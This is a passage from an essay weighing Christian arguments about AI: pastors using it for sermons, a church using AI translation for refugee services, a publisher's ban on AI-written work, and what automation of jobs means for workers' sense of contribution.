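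These figures don't show that pastors changed their minds in a year, because using AI for "preparation" is different from being comfortable with having it write a sermon. Preparation can mean anything from checking a date to generating the whole outline. Wax's objection applies fully only to pastors who hand over the central part of the work, and neither survey shows how many do.

Leamer accepts Wax's warning but denies that it is a reason to avoid AI. He writes that such critiques are "arguments for discernment." His best example is One Voice Fellowship, a Presbyterian church plant in Northern Virginia that mainly serves immigrants and refugees. It uses AI to translate its services into nearly 20 languages every week, which he says would not have been feasible before. Leamer is a friend and supporter of the church. He also runs a consulting firm in Washington and works on AI policy, so he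 has a professional interest in how people see the technology, though the example is no less real.

One Voice's use of translation software is a very good example of something Wax's warning doesn't apply to. A person still preaches in the same room as the refugees, and the software lets them understand him. If anything, the church has more presence than it would without AI, because people who might have gone to separate congregations, or sat through an hour of speech they couldn't understand, now worship together. The risk is mistranslation, since a small church is unlikely to have someone who can check a sermon on grace in each of the refugees' languages.

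Leamer's other hope is closer to what Wax fears. He wants a "TheologianGPT" that draws on 2,000 years of sermons and theology and has the approval of a trusted Christian institution. He intends it for research, but a pastor could as easily ask it for Sunday's sermon, and the institution's approval would make the pastor more comfortable doing so. Leamer also says that these tools free time for visiting the sick. That would be an excellent result if pastors used the time that way, but he offers no evidence that they do.

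Wax and Leamer may not disagree much, since Wax's own episode on AI was meant to cover its opportunities too.

### Writing

The firmest statement about writing in general comes from an editor at The Gospel Coalition, the website that publishes Wax's column, who says it has "drawn a line in the sand" against AI in the work it publishes. The editor calls writing an act of worship that AI cannot perform, and wants to read "words formed in another human soul" however good AI prose becomes. Wax did not write this statement, but he makes a very similar argument about sermons.

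The policy works well for a prayer or an essay about losing a child, where readers care that someone lived through the experience, but not for a notice about Easter Sunday parking. Most Christian publishing falls somewhere between the two, and readers often can't tell from the text whether a person wrote it. Under the policy, they therefore have to trust the editors, who have to trust their writers.

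### Jobs that involve no relationship

Wax doesn't appear to have said whether his concerns extend to ordinary employment, but the argument from presence plainly applies to some of it. A hospice nurse or a primary school teacher does part of the job by being a person who is present. A patient who gets flawless care from a robot may have no one with her who knows what dying means.

A woman who checks freight invoices for a shipping company, for example, never meets the customers. If software takes over the invoices and makes fewer mistakes, no customer loses anyone's presence. Her colleagues may miss her at lunch, but that is a weak reason to keep the job, and it doesn't apply if she works from home. On this argument alone, a Christian would have little reason to oppose replacing her.

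Noreen Herzfeld adds the worker's perspective in the Denver Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Work, and What it Means to Be Human*. She says that people who lose their work lose both income and the sense of being "a contributing and valued member of society." A better machine can't give the invoice checker that sense back, because the better it is at checking invoices, the less anyone needs her to do it.

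Herzfeld's argument has to be read carefully alongside the status view, which holds that the woman's worth never depended on her job. She can be worth as much as before and still feel useless, and feeling useless is bad for people. But if she has lost a *sense* of contributing, other things might restore it, such as a different job, raising children or running the church's food bank. She would also need money, which reassurance about her dignity would not provide.

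A Gospel Coalition podcast conversation with Michael Graham and Keith Plummer distinguishes toil from truly human labour. The Bible supports this distinction, since Adam has a garden to tend in Genesis 2, before anything has gone wrong, and work becomes painful only in Genesis 3. So a Christian could welcome software that removes drudgery but resist software that removes good work. The two are hard to tell apart, however. Checking invoices sounds like toil to a theologian, but the woman who does it may take pride in catching errors that others miss.

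Another Christian argument applies to the invoice checker even if she keeps her job. A 2023 essay in Christianity Today warns that people in any line of work can start to work like machines, prizing speed over everything and following formulas when they should use judgment. The writer is tempted by lazy language and sloppiness with facts. The warning is close to what the notes to Wax's podcast call "machine-like" habits, and it may be the most natural way to extend his thinking to employment. It would also give Christians a reason to object if a company kept the invoice checker but had her approve one of the software's decisions every four seconds, with no time to read them.
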